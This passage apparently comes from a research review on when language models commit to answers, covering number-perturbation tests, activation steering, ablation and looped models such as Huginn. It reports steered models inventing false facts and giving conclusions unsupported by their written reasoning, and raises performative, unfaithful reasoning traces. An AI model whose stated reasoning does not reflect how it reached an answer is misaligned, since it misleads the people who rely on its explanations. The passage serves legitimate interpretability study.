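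Scalena and colleagues used a milder change. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, they altered some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction and then demanded an answer:

| Where the numbers were altered | Answer kept, 20% of numbers altered | Answer kept, 50% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the boundary, later text removed | 61% | 27% |
| After the boundary, earlier text intact | 95% | 72% |

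Reasoning before the boundary evidently matters more than reasoning after it. The comparison makes damage to the later text look somewhat less harmful, because the model could still read the intact solution before it. Random changes to numbers are also a weaker test than a coherent false argument, because they don't support any particular answer. Heavy damage after the boundary still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The boundary therefore marks where the answer becomes stable under the model's own reasoning, but other reasoning can still change it.

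### Steering the decoded answer

Researchers can also edit a language model's activity, as they did with the Sokoban agent's. In steering, they add the activity that a probe reads to the model's own while it writes. If h is the activity in one layer, the steered activity is

h′ = h + αv

where v is the average activity before one choice minus the average before the other, and α sets the strength and direction of the push.

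Esakkiraja and colleagues took v from the moment before the reasoning began. At full strength, steering reversed the decision about the tool in 11 to 79 percent of the cases tested, depending on the model, the prompts and the direction of steering (the paper's summary gives 7 to 79 percent). Steering with equally scaled activity from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

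The unrelated activity is a strong control that makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. But the researchers kept adding v while the model reasoned and answered, so they showed only that adding it can influence the decision at some point in the run. They left open whether the decision already existed when v could first be read. On one set of prompts, full-strength steering reversed 49 and 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions in the two directions when the model reasoned first, but only 18 and 29 percent when it didn't. This suggests that the reasoning still mattered, because reasoning first should not have made an already fixed choice so much easier to reverse.

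Cox and colleagues found that steering with their probe also changed answers more often than random pushes of the same size. In some runs the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others it gave correct reasons and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The second pattern suggests that the answer did not depend on the written reasons, but as the researchers note, it could also arise because they were still steering when the model wrote its answer. In a sample of 200 steered runs with wrong answers, a language model judge found that 108 contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow, so in many cases steering had probably damaged the reasoning in general.

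GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained specifically to reason, behaved differently. The probe's AUC for anachronisms was above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect on the answers. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on what they write. A researcher could test this by steering only at the last token before the reasoning and then leaving the model alone. If the answer still changed, the early activity must have influenced everything that followed.

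*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes the reverse operation, removing the activity associated with the answer. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases for one model and task. That is good evidence that the model uses this activity, but it doesn't show when the model settled on the answer.

### Models that loop before they write

Some language models do have a recurrent state. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, applies the same block of layers many times before it writes each token. If e is the encoded text and R is the repeated block, then

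s(k+1) = R(s(k), e)

where k counts the loops. This has the same form as the update of a recurrent agent with constant input, and it resembles the ticks of the Sokoban network. The state s can settle on an answer over many loops without a word of written reasoning.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), an early study, tracked intermediate results and final answers through Huginn's loops and found no clear order between them. Its readings also changed abruptly between layers within the repeated block, depending on where and how the researchers decoded the state.

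*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the apparent date of an answer can depend on the decoder used to read it. Given a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Huginn had "Tokyo" as its leading answer by loops 2 to 3 and kept it through all 16. But each decoder worked only in the one or two loops before the loop it was built for. The answer was readable at loops 2 to 3 with a decoder built for loop 4, but only at loops 14 to 15 with the main decoder, so using the main decoder alone would have dated the answer about 12 loops too late. In the examples given, a harder question also took longer: the currency used in the country with the Eiffel Tower became readable by loop 3. Another looped model, Ouro, lost this content at the end of each loop and computed it again in the next, so an answer that was readable in every loop had not necessarily been stored.

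*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities that Huginn gave to four possible answers over 30 loops. The probabilities were spread out at first, then favoured one option, and sometimes moved to another, so an early favourite was not always the final answer. When the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one, the probabilities stayed spread out. This check shows that forcing an answer at every loop doesn't by itself produce a clear favourite.

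Researchers can also run a swap test on such a state. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), models solved problems that required following a chain of up to eight links, using a series of internal states instead of written steps. The researchers took pairs of problems that differed at one link, moved the internal state from one problem into the other at a chosen step, and let the model compute the remaining states. In one design, whether the answer followed the transplanted state depended in an orderly way on the step and on how far along the chain the difference lay, which fits a search that moves forward through the chain. The pattern was less clear in a less constrained design, so a recurrent state alone does not guarantee that a model reaches its answer in datable steps.
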